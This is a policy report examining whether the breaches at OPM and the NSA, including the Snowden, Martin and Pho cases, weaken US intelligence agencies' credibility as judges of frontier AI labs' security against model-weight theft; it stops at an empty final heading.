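# Whether intelligence agencies' own breaches undermine their credibility as security assessors

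## What state agencies would do as judges of AI lab security

Foreign intelligence services want to steal what frontier AI labs make. These labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since June 2026 the US government has given its intelligence agencies, especially the National Security Agency (NSA), a growing part in testing the labs' models and helping to defend the labs. The agencies could also act as security assessors, testing a lab's defences and judging whether they are good enough. Few organisations know more about espionage, but these agencies and the government they serve have lost personnel files, secret documents and hacking tools of their own, so it is not obvious that they should judge other organisations' security.

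### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are worth stealing. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Prices have changed since then, but a thief still avoids almost all the cost, as well as any restrictions and monitoring the lab imposes on its customers.

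Labs also hold research methods that spies would like to have. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares the theft of methods with the theft of model weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can use it for every model they build afterwards. Methods are also much harder to protect, because a good idea may be short enough to explain in a phone call, while frontier weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers.

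According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies as well as government secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the same hearing that American counterintelligence had fallen well behind, partly because counterterrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

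### What an assessor does

Assessors first decide which kind of attacker to judge the lab against, because a lab can be safe from criminals but vulnerable to a state. They then read the lab's rules, interview its staff and inspect its systems. They usually also send in a red team, testers who attack with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. At the end, they have a verdict and a list of the weaknesses they found.

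State agencies judging a lab's security would have to consider many kinds of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to get at a lab's research. Besides exploiting a flaw in a program, an attacker could bribe an engineer, get a spy hired, tamper with a supplier's equipment or film a screen through a window.

Doing this well takes five different abilities:

- *Threat knowledge* means knowing who attacks, what they want and how they work. In September 2026, for example, the NSA (2026) and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the answers of American ones.
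- *Attack skill* means being able to carry out such an attack oneself. A tester with this skill might talk a help desk into resetting a password and work from there to the server that holds the weights.
- *Judgement* means telling a well-defended system from a weak one and setting the standard it must meet. An assessor needs it to decide, say, whether researchers may work on secret training methods at home.
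- *Custody* means keeping safe what the assessor learns, above all the list of weaknesses. The red team's report has to sit where neither a hacker nor a disgruntled employee can copy it.
- *Candour* means reporting findings and one's own failures truthfully and promptly. If the red team's report does leak, the assessor tells the lab at once, so that the lab can close the holes before someone uses them.

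Excellent hackers can be careless with their own laptops, and a careful office may be bad at finding flaws. A breach can therefore be strong evidence that an agency protects its own systems poorly, but weak evidence that it is bad at finding flaws in others'.

### Which agencies are meant

Only some of the federal bodies in this argument are spy agencies. The NSA intercepts communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the work of all the intelligence agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is partly an intelligence agency, because it hunts foreign spies inside the United States, but most of its work is law enforcement.

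Two other bodies collect no intelligence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises companies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the government's human resources department.

This report discusses "the government" as a whole mainly because a lab that agrees to a government review cannot choose which officials see its information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the government's reviews of unreleased models. Agencies also share suppliers, contractors and many security rules, so a weakness in one may well exist in others. Grouping them together can still mislead, because a failure at the Office of Personnel Management may have little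 bearing on how well the NSA can hack.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, in effect a set of secret tests of how good an AI model is at hacking. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting CISA and several White House officials.

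Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it creates no licence or approval requirement for new models. An earlier draft had a period of 90 days, which Trump rejected shortly before he was due to sign it.

It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, said that a company can decline the programme but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA applies it through a test that the company can neither see nor contest. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew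 and sometimes slowing them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

The secrecy of these reviews has also drawn criticism. The leading labs agreed to the framework for them at the White House in early August, and the administration does not plan to publish it. In Nolan's piece, Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to do the job, said that oversight should happen where people can see and question it. Civilian testers may not be open either. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) discussed reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had been told to stop publishing its findings. A closed process gives labs little evidence for judging whether an assessor is candid.

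All of this concerns what a model can do. A test of hacking ability may show that a model could break into a bank, but not whether a spy could break into the lab and steal the model. The order addresses safekeeping during these reviews only on the government's side. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure, but doesn't specify what those requirements are.

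National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump issued on 5 June, covers lab security. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, describes partnerships that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to develop with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partners would share intelligence about threats, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff and strengthen the protection of data centres. The joint red-team exercises are the closest thing in either document to a state assessment of a lab's defences, but they fall short of a verdict because companies can withdraw and do not have to pass.

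### What the NSA wants from the labs

The NSA's public statements since then point to a closer relationship. At a conference in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. A copy on a government system would give spies another place to steal the weights, a risk the government avoids if the model stays on the company's servers.

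Kosiba was speaking partly as a customer, because the NSA was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One. Officials said the agency used it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work is some evidence of the agency's skill at attacking networks, but it also means the agency would be judging companies whose products it wants to use.

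In a statement on 8 December 2026, the NSA presented itself as a defender of AI labs. It said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs against the threat (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

The statement was also a response to bad press. Two days earlier, VandeHei had reported that at least three labs had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) also recounted reports that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down but, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*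 (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out, it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. It may have had good reasons for not saying, but the labs would be relying on the same agency to tell them when something had gone wrong.

### RAND's five security levels

Assessors need a standard for judging lab security, and neither the order nor the published accounts of the memorandum provide one. RAND's 2024 study does, at least in outline. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including six government information-security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. The study sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and describes a level of security to match each class.

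| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but start with access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
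| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence services in their routine work | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

State-grade attackers, those with the money, people and patience of a leading intelligence service, occupy the top two levels of difficulty, 4 and 5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. The definition of level 5 security is cautious, requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim a system would stop most level 5 attacks.

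In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme from weights to research methods. They held a workshop with 20 experts and wrote five matching levels that build on the measures for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing sensitive work only with the people who need it. Level 3 adds a programme against insider threats, with software that looks for unusual staff behaviour. By level 5, the most sensitive work happens only in isolated, shielded buildings, and the researchers have security clearances or an equivalent. Some of them may have to live on site.

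Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at levels 4 and 5 could require government help, and they advise labs that may need level 5 to explore partnerships with the national security community early. This supports state help with building defences, but they do not argue that the state should also assess those defences.

The benchmarks are minimum estimates and are not meant to be a complete standard, so an assessor has to judge whether a lab that does things differently is equally safe. The experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought that shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Whoever appoints the assessor therefore also partly decides how strict the standard will be.

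### The argument and the objection

The case for state assessors runs as follows.

1. The most dangerous thieves of model weights are foreign intelligence services, which can mount attacks at levels 4 and 5.
2. To tell whether a lab would withstand such an attack, an assessor has to know how these services work and be able to try their methods.
3. American intelligence agencies watch foreign services for a living and carry out operations of the same kind themselves. Much of what they know is classified, so a private tester cannot simply read up on it.
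4. Intelligence agencies should therefore judge the security of AI labs, or at least have a large part in judging it.

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models, but the argument above depends on the agency being good at testing companies rather than models.

The objection starts from the government's own record.

1. Anyone who judges other people's security should first have shown that they can protect themselves.
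2. The US government has repeatedly failed to. Hackers took personnel records from OPM, Edward Snowden walked out of the NSA with secret documents, hacking tools escaped from both the NSA and the CIA, and federal agencies missed the Russian spies who came in through software from the company SolarWinds.
3. Its verdict on a lab's defences therefore deserves little trust.
4. An assessment also leaves the assessor holding a list of the lab's weaknesses, and a government that lost its own secrets may lose that list as well.
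5. Labs should therefore look elsewhere for a judge.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises something close to the fourth point. It warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. This risk is separate from whether an agency's assessments are accurate, because an agency could judge a lab's defences very well and still be the wrong place to keep the results.

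## The theft of US personnel records from OPM

In 2014 and 2015, hackers stole files on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources office. At the time, OPM ran the background investigations that most federal agencies used to decide who could see classified material. Its own auditors had warned about its security since 2007.

### Two intruders

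On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, a Homeland Security computer emergency team that later became part of CISA, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The tip had come from a third party, according to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*. Drawing on a timeline by congressional investigators, the security news site Krebs on Security (2016) reported that OPM and US-CERT then chose to watch the hackers for a while, hoping to learn what they were after.

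Watching an intruder is a normal counterintelligence method, but it is risky if another has gone unnoticed. On 7 May a second hacker logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM. This hacker installed malicious software and a back door, a hidden way to get back in.

The first intruder, meanwhile, was getting close to the background-investigation files and had installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. OPM and the Department of Homeland Security decided that they had watched for long enough, and on 27 May they expelled the intruder in an operation they called the "Big Bang". OPM was confident that the operation had worked, but the second intruder was still in its network.

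Over the summer the hackers registered a web address that looked like an OPM training site and used it to control their software. They copied the background-investigation files in July and August. In December they reached a data centre at the Interior Department, where OPM also kept records, and took 4.2 million personnel files. They began stealing fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM saw the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April, more than eleven months after the login with the KeyPoint credentials. CBS News reported that a contract employee had traced the flow of stolen data to an internet address.

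Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that the earliest traces of the hackers dated from July 2012, but that OPM started logging traffic in and out of its background-investigation system only in March 2014. Investigators know that the hackers took manuals describing OPM's network, which would have helped them find the files later, but will probably never know what else the hackers took before logging began.

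### What the hackers took

On 4 June 2015 OPM disclosed the theft of the 4.2 million personnel files, which held Social Security numbers, job assignments and performance ratings. On 9 July OPM (2015) announced that the hackers had also taken background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. About 3.6 million people were affected by both thefts, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015), which brings the total to about 22.1 million.

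The hackers stole fingerprints, which, unlike Social Security numbers, victims cannot replace. OPM first said they had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. In September it raised the figure to 5.6 million after finding archived records that nobody had analysed (Schumach, 2015, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*).

The background files were the most valuable records stolen. *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015) describes their contents. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a 127-page form, the SF-86, which asks where they have lived and worked for the past ten years and which foreigners they know. It also covers debts, drug use, drinking that has harmed their work or finances and, with some exceptions, mental health treatment. Investigators then interview neighbours, colleagues and relatives, and add their notes. A file may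 also contain tax returns and lie-detector results, though it was unclear whether the hackers got those.

A spy service could use such a file to find someone with access to secrets and a reason to sell them, or to write a convincing email that tricks someone into opening an infected attachment. It could also look for diplomats who were missing from the records. The CIA did its own background checks, so an American diplomat with no OPM file might well be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security cites a *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing for this reason.

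James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* quotes him as saying of the chance to steal such data from another country, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a moment". China called the speculation about its role irresponsible but did not explicitly deny involvement.

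### The House report and the Democratic reply

*The OPM Data Breach* (September 2016), a 241-page report by Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee, concluded after a year-long investigation that OPM could have prevented the breach. It found that OPM's leaders had not heeded their inspector general, the agency's independent internal auditor, and had spent too little on security. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 budget year, the least of the 24 agencies the report compared. The Small Business Administration, a much less sensitive agency, spent $10 million.

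The House Oversight Committee blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" for the breach. The best evidence for this is that OPM was slow to adopt a basic security measure. The government had required agencies to have staff log in with an identity card as well as a password, but in spring 2014, according to the committee's report, 99 per cent of OPM's users needed only a password. A stolen password would have been far less useful if OPM had enforced the rule.

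The report also accused OPM of misleading the public about the damage and making false statements to Congress. The growing totals are weak evidence for this, because counts often rise as investigators find more. OPM's treatment of the committee looks worse. OPM blacked out most of the names in a visitor log, and returned a security company's equipment with the data deleted while a congressional order to preserve evidence was in force. It began to cooperate more fully only after a subpoena in February 2016. An assessor that treated a lab this way would fail on candour, even if its technical work were good.

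Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report and released his own 21-page staff memo. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) put much more weight on contractors than the report did. The hackers had used a contractor's credentials to get into OPM and had also stolen data from contractors. The government's security requirements for these companies were inadequate. Cummings also defended OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, whose new tools had caught the second intruder.

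The House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), the record of a June 2015 hearing, supports some of this. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, had confirmed the day before the hearing that the hackers got in with a KeyPoint login, and Cummings said that KeyPoint apparently lacked the logs to show how much data was taken. A second contractor, USIS, had also been breached and took seven months to answer questions about whose data it had lost. But the contractors' failings do not excuse OPM, which had left its network open to anyone with a contractor's password. A lab that gives sensitive material to an agency also relies on the agency's contractors, and on the agency's judgment about how far to trust them.

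### The warnings from the inspector general

Federal agencies are supposed to review the security of each computer system before they use it. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) describes two steps in this review. In certification, reviewers check whether the system's protections meet the requirements. In accreditation, a manager formally approves the system for use and accepts the remaining risk. OPM called the two steps together "authorization" and had to repeat them every three years for its major systems.

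In the 2014 budget year 21 systems were due for this review, and OPM failed to finish 11 of them on time. It therefore ran 11 of its 47 major systems without a valid accreditation. Two of these were support systems on which more than 65 per cent of the systems OPM operated itself depended. Another two belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. (One of the 11 was partly the inspector general's own, a tool for tracking audit recommendations that held no personal data.)

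The inspector general said in a later audit, quoted in GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017), that a system without accreditation is much more likely to have undiscovered weaknesses, though the missing accreditation doesn't prove that it is insecure.

The auditors had also found more specific problems, which Esser (2015) described to Congress on behalf of the inspector general's office in *Statement of Michael R. Esser*. In 2007 the office reported that OPM lacked security policies. In 2009 it added that nobody was in overall charge of security, which OPM had left to individual departments, often to staff untrained in it. The office repeated this warning every year until 2013. By 2014 OPM had no complete list of its own servers and databases, some of its scans for weaknesses did not work, and none of its 47 major applications required an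 identity card.

OPM disputed some of the findings. At another hearing, printed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), the chairman read out an exchange from 2012. OPM's technology office had objected to the inspector general's most serious rating, partly on the grounds that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year. The inspector general replied that OPM had lost such data in numerous incidents. The earliest traces of the hackers also date from 2012.

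In November 2014 the inspector general advised OPM to consider shutting down the systems that had no accreditation, but OPM shut down none of them. Archuleta told Congress that a shutdown would have stopped OPM from paying retirees and issuing new clearances. This was a serious objection, but OPM could have done something less drastic, such as taking the files of people it was no longer investigating off the network. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, asked why it had kept them there.

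The advice also came too late to protect the background files, which the hackers had copied that summer. Following it might have prevented the two later thefts, although nobody has shown that the hackers used the systems in question. The earlier warnings matter more, because OPM had years to act on them.

OPM did begin to bring security under one office in 2012, and it set up a centre that monitored its network around the clock. Because of these changes, the inspector general lowered its rating of the management problem from "material weakness" to "significant deficiency" in November 2014. By then the second intruder had been inside the network for six months. It had also dropped its concerns about accreditation in 2012, but the problem returned. The inspector general's judgement was good but imperfect, since it identified the right weaknesses years in advance but could not tell that someone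 was exploiting them.

Accreditation got worse after the breach. In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or soon would, according to an audit quoted by beSpacific. Two months later Archuleta told Congress that only one of the 11 systems was still out of date, and that the rest had received extensions or limited authorizations. The inspector general did not accept this way of counting, and the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015) found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General* that there were still 18 a year later.

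The inspector general's office is a state assessor, and its record is evidence that government bodies can judge security. But it lacked the power to make OPM act. An assessor of AI labs could have the same problem, since the partnerships planned in June 2026 leave companies free to withdraw.

### Whether OPM's failure counts against the intelligence agencies

OPM is not an intelligence agency, so its carelessness is weak evidence about the NSA's skills. The intelligence agencies reportedly refused to merge their own database of clearance holders, Scattered Castles, with OPM's because they feared hackers. According to press reports, however, the two systems had begun to share some information by 2014. Officials denied that the hack had affected Scattered Castles but would not say whether the systems were linked.

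Keeping a separate database only partly protected the agencies' staff, because of poor record security elsewhere in the government. The USIS breach exposed intelligence community employees, and Will Hurd, a congressman and former intelligence officer, said that OPM probably held his file. The CIA officers in Beijing were at risk because OPM had no files on them.

Cummings also pointed out that nobody in the intelligence community had detected the hackers. This is weaker evidence against the agencies than it sounds, because defending OPM's network was mainly the job of OPM and Homeland Security, and Homeland Security's EINSTEIN sensors recognised only known intruders. The failure does count against US-CERT, which was working with OPM when the second hacker arrived, though OPM's poor logs made that hacker hard to detect. The lesson for a lab is that an agency may know exactly what a foreign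 service wants to steal and still not notice the theft.

### Where the files are now

In 2016 the president assigned the Defense Department to build and run new computer systems for background investigations. The department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now holds the records and carries out about 2 million investigations a year. Its new system, National Background Investigation Services, should have been ready in 2019.

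The new system was still unfinished in February 2026, when Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, testified about it. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) said that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. It had paused development in 2024 and then decided to modernise the old systems instead of replacing everything. GAO now considered the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, under which development would finish in 2027.

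The delay is a security problem because the old systems stay in use. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*, an account of a GAO audit, warned that these systems left millions of files exposed to hackers and to insiders who misuse their access. GAO had also made recommendations on the new system's cybersecurity, and ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) still listed cybersecurity planning among its concerns after the February hearing. These are warnings of risk, not findings of a new theft, but OPM received similar warnings for seven years before its breach came to light.

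AI labs may soon have to rely on this system. RAND's strictest level of protection for research methods requires researchers to hold clearances or an equivalent, and private testers would need clearances to work with classified intelligence about attackers. The government would then hold files on the debts, foreign friends and medical histories of people with access to a lab's most valuable secrets. A spy service that stole those files would learn whom to approach and how to pressure them. A lab could limit the damage by seeking clearances only for the few people who need them, though a thief would also learn from the short list who mattered most.

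## Edward Snowden's disclosures and the NSA's repairs

The NSA's job, unlike OPM's, includes protecting secret networks. Yet in 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the agency's computers in Hawaii, copied a very large number of its classified documents and gave some of them to journalists.

People still disagree about whether Snowden was right to make the disclosures, but they were a security failure either way. In 2016, human rights groups urged the president to pardon him, while the members of the House Intelligence Committee wrote to the president that Snowden was a criminal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath*.

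### How Snowden copied the files

Much of what the public knows about the theft comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which committee staff wrote after a two-year inquiry. Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a systems administrator for Dell. Administrators maintain computers and networks, so they can often open files that ordinary users cannot. His duties included moving large numbers of files between servers.

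Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, using methods that required no advanced skill. Two common programs, wget and DownThemAll, automatically fetched long lists of pages and files. Both were available on the classified networks because administrators used them for legitimate work. Where an internal site's pages were numbered in sequence, he wrote a short script to collect them all. He also searched his colleagues' personal network drives and asked several colleagues for their security credentials to open files his own account could not. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

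Snowden first saved the files on his own network drive. Getting them out of the building was harder, because the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktop computers connected to the network. In late August he asked for a "thin-on-thick" machine, a desktop computer used only to operate a virtual computer on a central server. Many people in Hawaii had one, so he needed no special approval. This set-up had a loophole that let him remove files, and the committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about it.

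In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst helping to defend military networks against foreign hackers. The job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk had no thin-on-thick machine, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to take files out.

### What should have stopped him

The NSA missed a warning before it gave Snowden access. He had worked for the CIA, where one supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about six months. When he applied for a contractor job at the NSA in 2009, the agency looked him up in the clearance database Scattered Castles and found nothing against him. About three weeks later a new entry appeared in his record, but the system did not alert the NSA. Because of that entry, the CIA refused him access to its information in 2010, though the committee could not say whether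 the NSA would have done the same.

Snowden's clearance then came up for renewal. USIS, the OPM contractor that hackers later breached, finished the background check in May 2011 without speaking to his CIA supervisors or even confirming that he had worked there.

In Hawaii, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA's automatic alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off, because he routinely moved large amounts of data for work. A dishonest administrator is hard to catch because theft can look like routine work, so the better defences limit what one person can do alone.

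The committee named three fairly simple measures that would have greatly reduced the theft or prevented it:

- software that detects the misuse of downloading tools such as wget
- disabling disc drives and USB ports for staff who do not need them
- requiring a second person to take part whenever someone copies data to a disc or USB stick

The NSA learned of the theft too late to stop it. In mid-May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published its first story based on his documents. By then almost eleven months had passed since the mass downloads began, about as long as OPM took to notice its second intruder.

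### The dispute over the House report

According to the committee, Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's own network and a top-secret network that all the intelligence agencies share. Printed out, the documents would make a pile more than three miles high.

Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the figure "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016) and said it reflected what officials thought Snowden might have had access to. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argued that Snowden had moved 1.5 million documents as part of his job but not taken them all.

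The published documents are too few to settle this. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, which would be fewer than 1,500 documents. The government was unsure how many of the rest had reached anyone else. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small part of them. The 1.5 million figure is therefore better treated as a high estimate than an established count. A lab with secrets on those networks would have faced the same uncertainty and had to assume that everything Snowden could reach had been taken.

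Critics also attacked the report's fairness. The committee had adopted it unanimously, according to its press release, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), but at first published only a three-page summary. Barton Gellman, who had covered the documents for the *Washington Post*, called the summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest" in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He judged four of its six claims plainly false and a fifth hard to believe, Fortune (2016) reported.

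The critics have a point about the evidence. Committee staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues because they wanted to avoid disturbing a future prosecution. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The summary also states without qualification that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but a footnote in the full report says that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records showing that he did.

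But much of this dispute is about Snowden's character and motives. The account of how he copied the files comes largely from the NSA's reconstruction, and the agency had little reason to make its security look worse than it was.

### The Secure the Net programme

The NSA started repairs the same month. Its programme, Secure the Net, eventually contained 40 measures to tighten controls on computers and data and to watch staff more closely. The director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

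Congress asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General carried out an audit between January and July 2016. It completed a secret report that August. The public saw a redacted version in June 2017, after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

The auditors picked seven of the 40 measures that they considered especially important for stopping insiders. All seven concerned people with *privileged access*, meaning more access than normal work requires. The auditors visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, but not Hawaii. They read policies, interviewed staff, tried to open server racks and tested whether the login controls kept people out of systems they weren't approved to use. Since the auditors chose the measures and sites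 deliberately, their results may not hold for the rest of the programme.

| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Effective | The NSA had a tiered model and a policy to go with it |
| Count the administrators and remove access they do not need | Effective | The NSA had identified them and introduced a process for approving access |
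| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
| Require a second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partial | Some high-risk administrators still did not need one |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on discs and USB sticks | Not effective | The number rose |
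| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective | The technology did not cover all of them |

The two failed reductions are the most revealing. Before the programme, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In 2013 it took privileged access away from some of these users, made them apply to get it back and reported a reduction. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after this change, but officials could not provide the numbers. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

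Much the same happened with the staff who could copy data to removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures, so officials guessed how many there had been. In January 2014 they made everyone apply again, found that the number of requests was lower than their guess, and declared the measure complete. Over the next year they approved more and more people.

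The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA technology official told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks. It assessed those risks in April 2016, after it had begun carrying out the measures. In some cases staff documented their work only after reporting a measure as complete.

This also bears on the NSA's ability as an assessor. An assessor has to tell whether an organisation has fixed a weakness or only recorded it as fixed, and the NSA got this wrong about its own network. It also gave Congress too favourable a picture, though the audit does not show that anyone meant to mislead. A competent assessor would not accept a lab's claim to have cut its number of administrators if the lab could not say how many it had before.

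The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but defended its record, calling its progress "a good news story" given how quickly it had to act and how large its network was. The auditors accepted that the agency had been under pressure and that no organisation can eliminate insider risk. They kept their findings because the NSA could have done more with the time it had.

The House Intelligence Committee was also dissatisfied with the pace of the repairs. In July 2014, a year after the first disclosures, many of the measures were unfinished, including simple ones such as requiring a second proof of identity from administrators. Four were still unfinished in August 2016, despite attention from Congress and an unusually clear account of what had gone wrong.

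### Harold Martin and Nghia Pho

Two other insiders were taking secrets home while the NSA made these repairs. On 27 August 2016, two days before the Pentagon's auditors issued their report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA and, like Snowden, for Booz Allen Hamilton. He had been taking classified material from several agencies since the late 1990s and kept it in his house, a shed and his car. Prosecutors said agents had seized about 50 terabytes of data and thousands of pages of documents. The FBI found him while investigating that month's leak of NSA hacking tools, but prosecutors never charged him with the leak or with giving secrets to anyone. He pleaded guilty in March 2019 to keeping national defence information, and that July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

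Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, took classified material home from 2010 until March 2015. He was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the unit that broke into foreign computers. Prosecutors described the amount he took as massive but gave no figure. Pho said he wanted to work in the evenings to earn a better performance review. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained files from his home computer through its Kaspersky antivirus software. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers. Pho pleaded guilty in December 2017, and in September 2018 a judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

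Martin began taking material long before Secure the Net, so most of what he took is not evidence that the programme failed. Pho's case is a clearer test because he continued for 21 months after Snowden's disclosures, while working in a unit whose files were among the agency's most sensitive. His case also shows that an insider can expose an agency's secrets without wanting to harm it. If a member of an assessment team took a lab's list of weaknesses home to finish a report, a foreign service might only have to break into a home computer to get it.

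### The NSA's security since 2016

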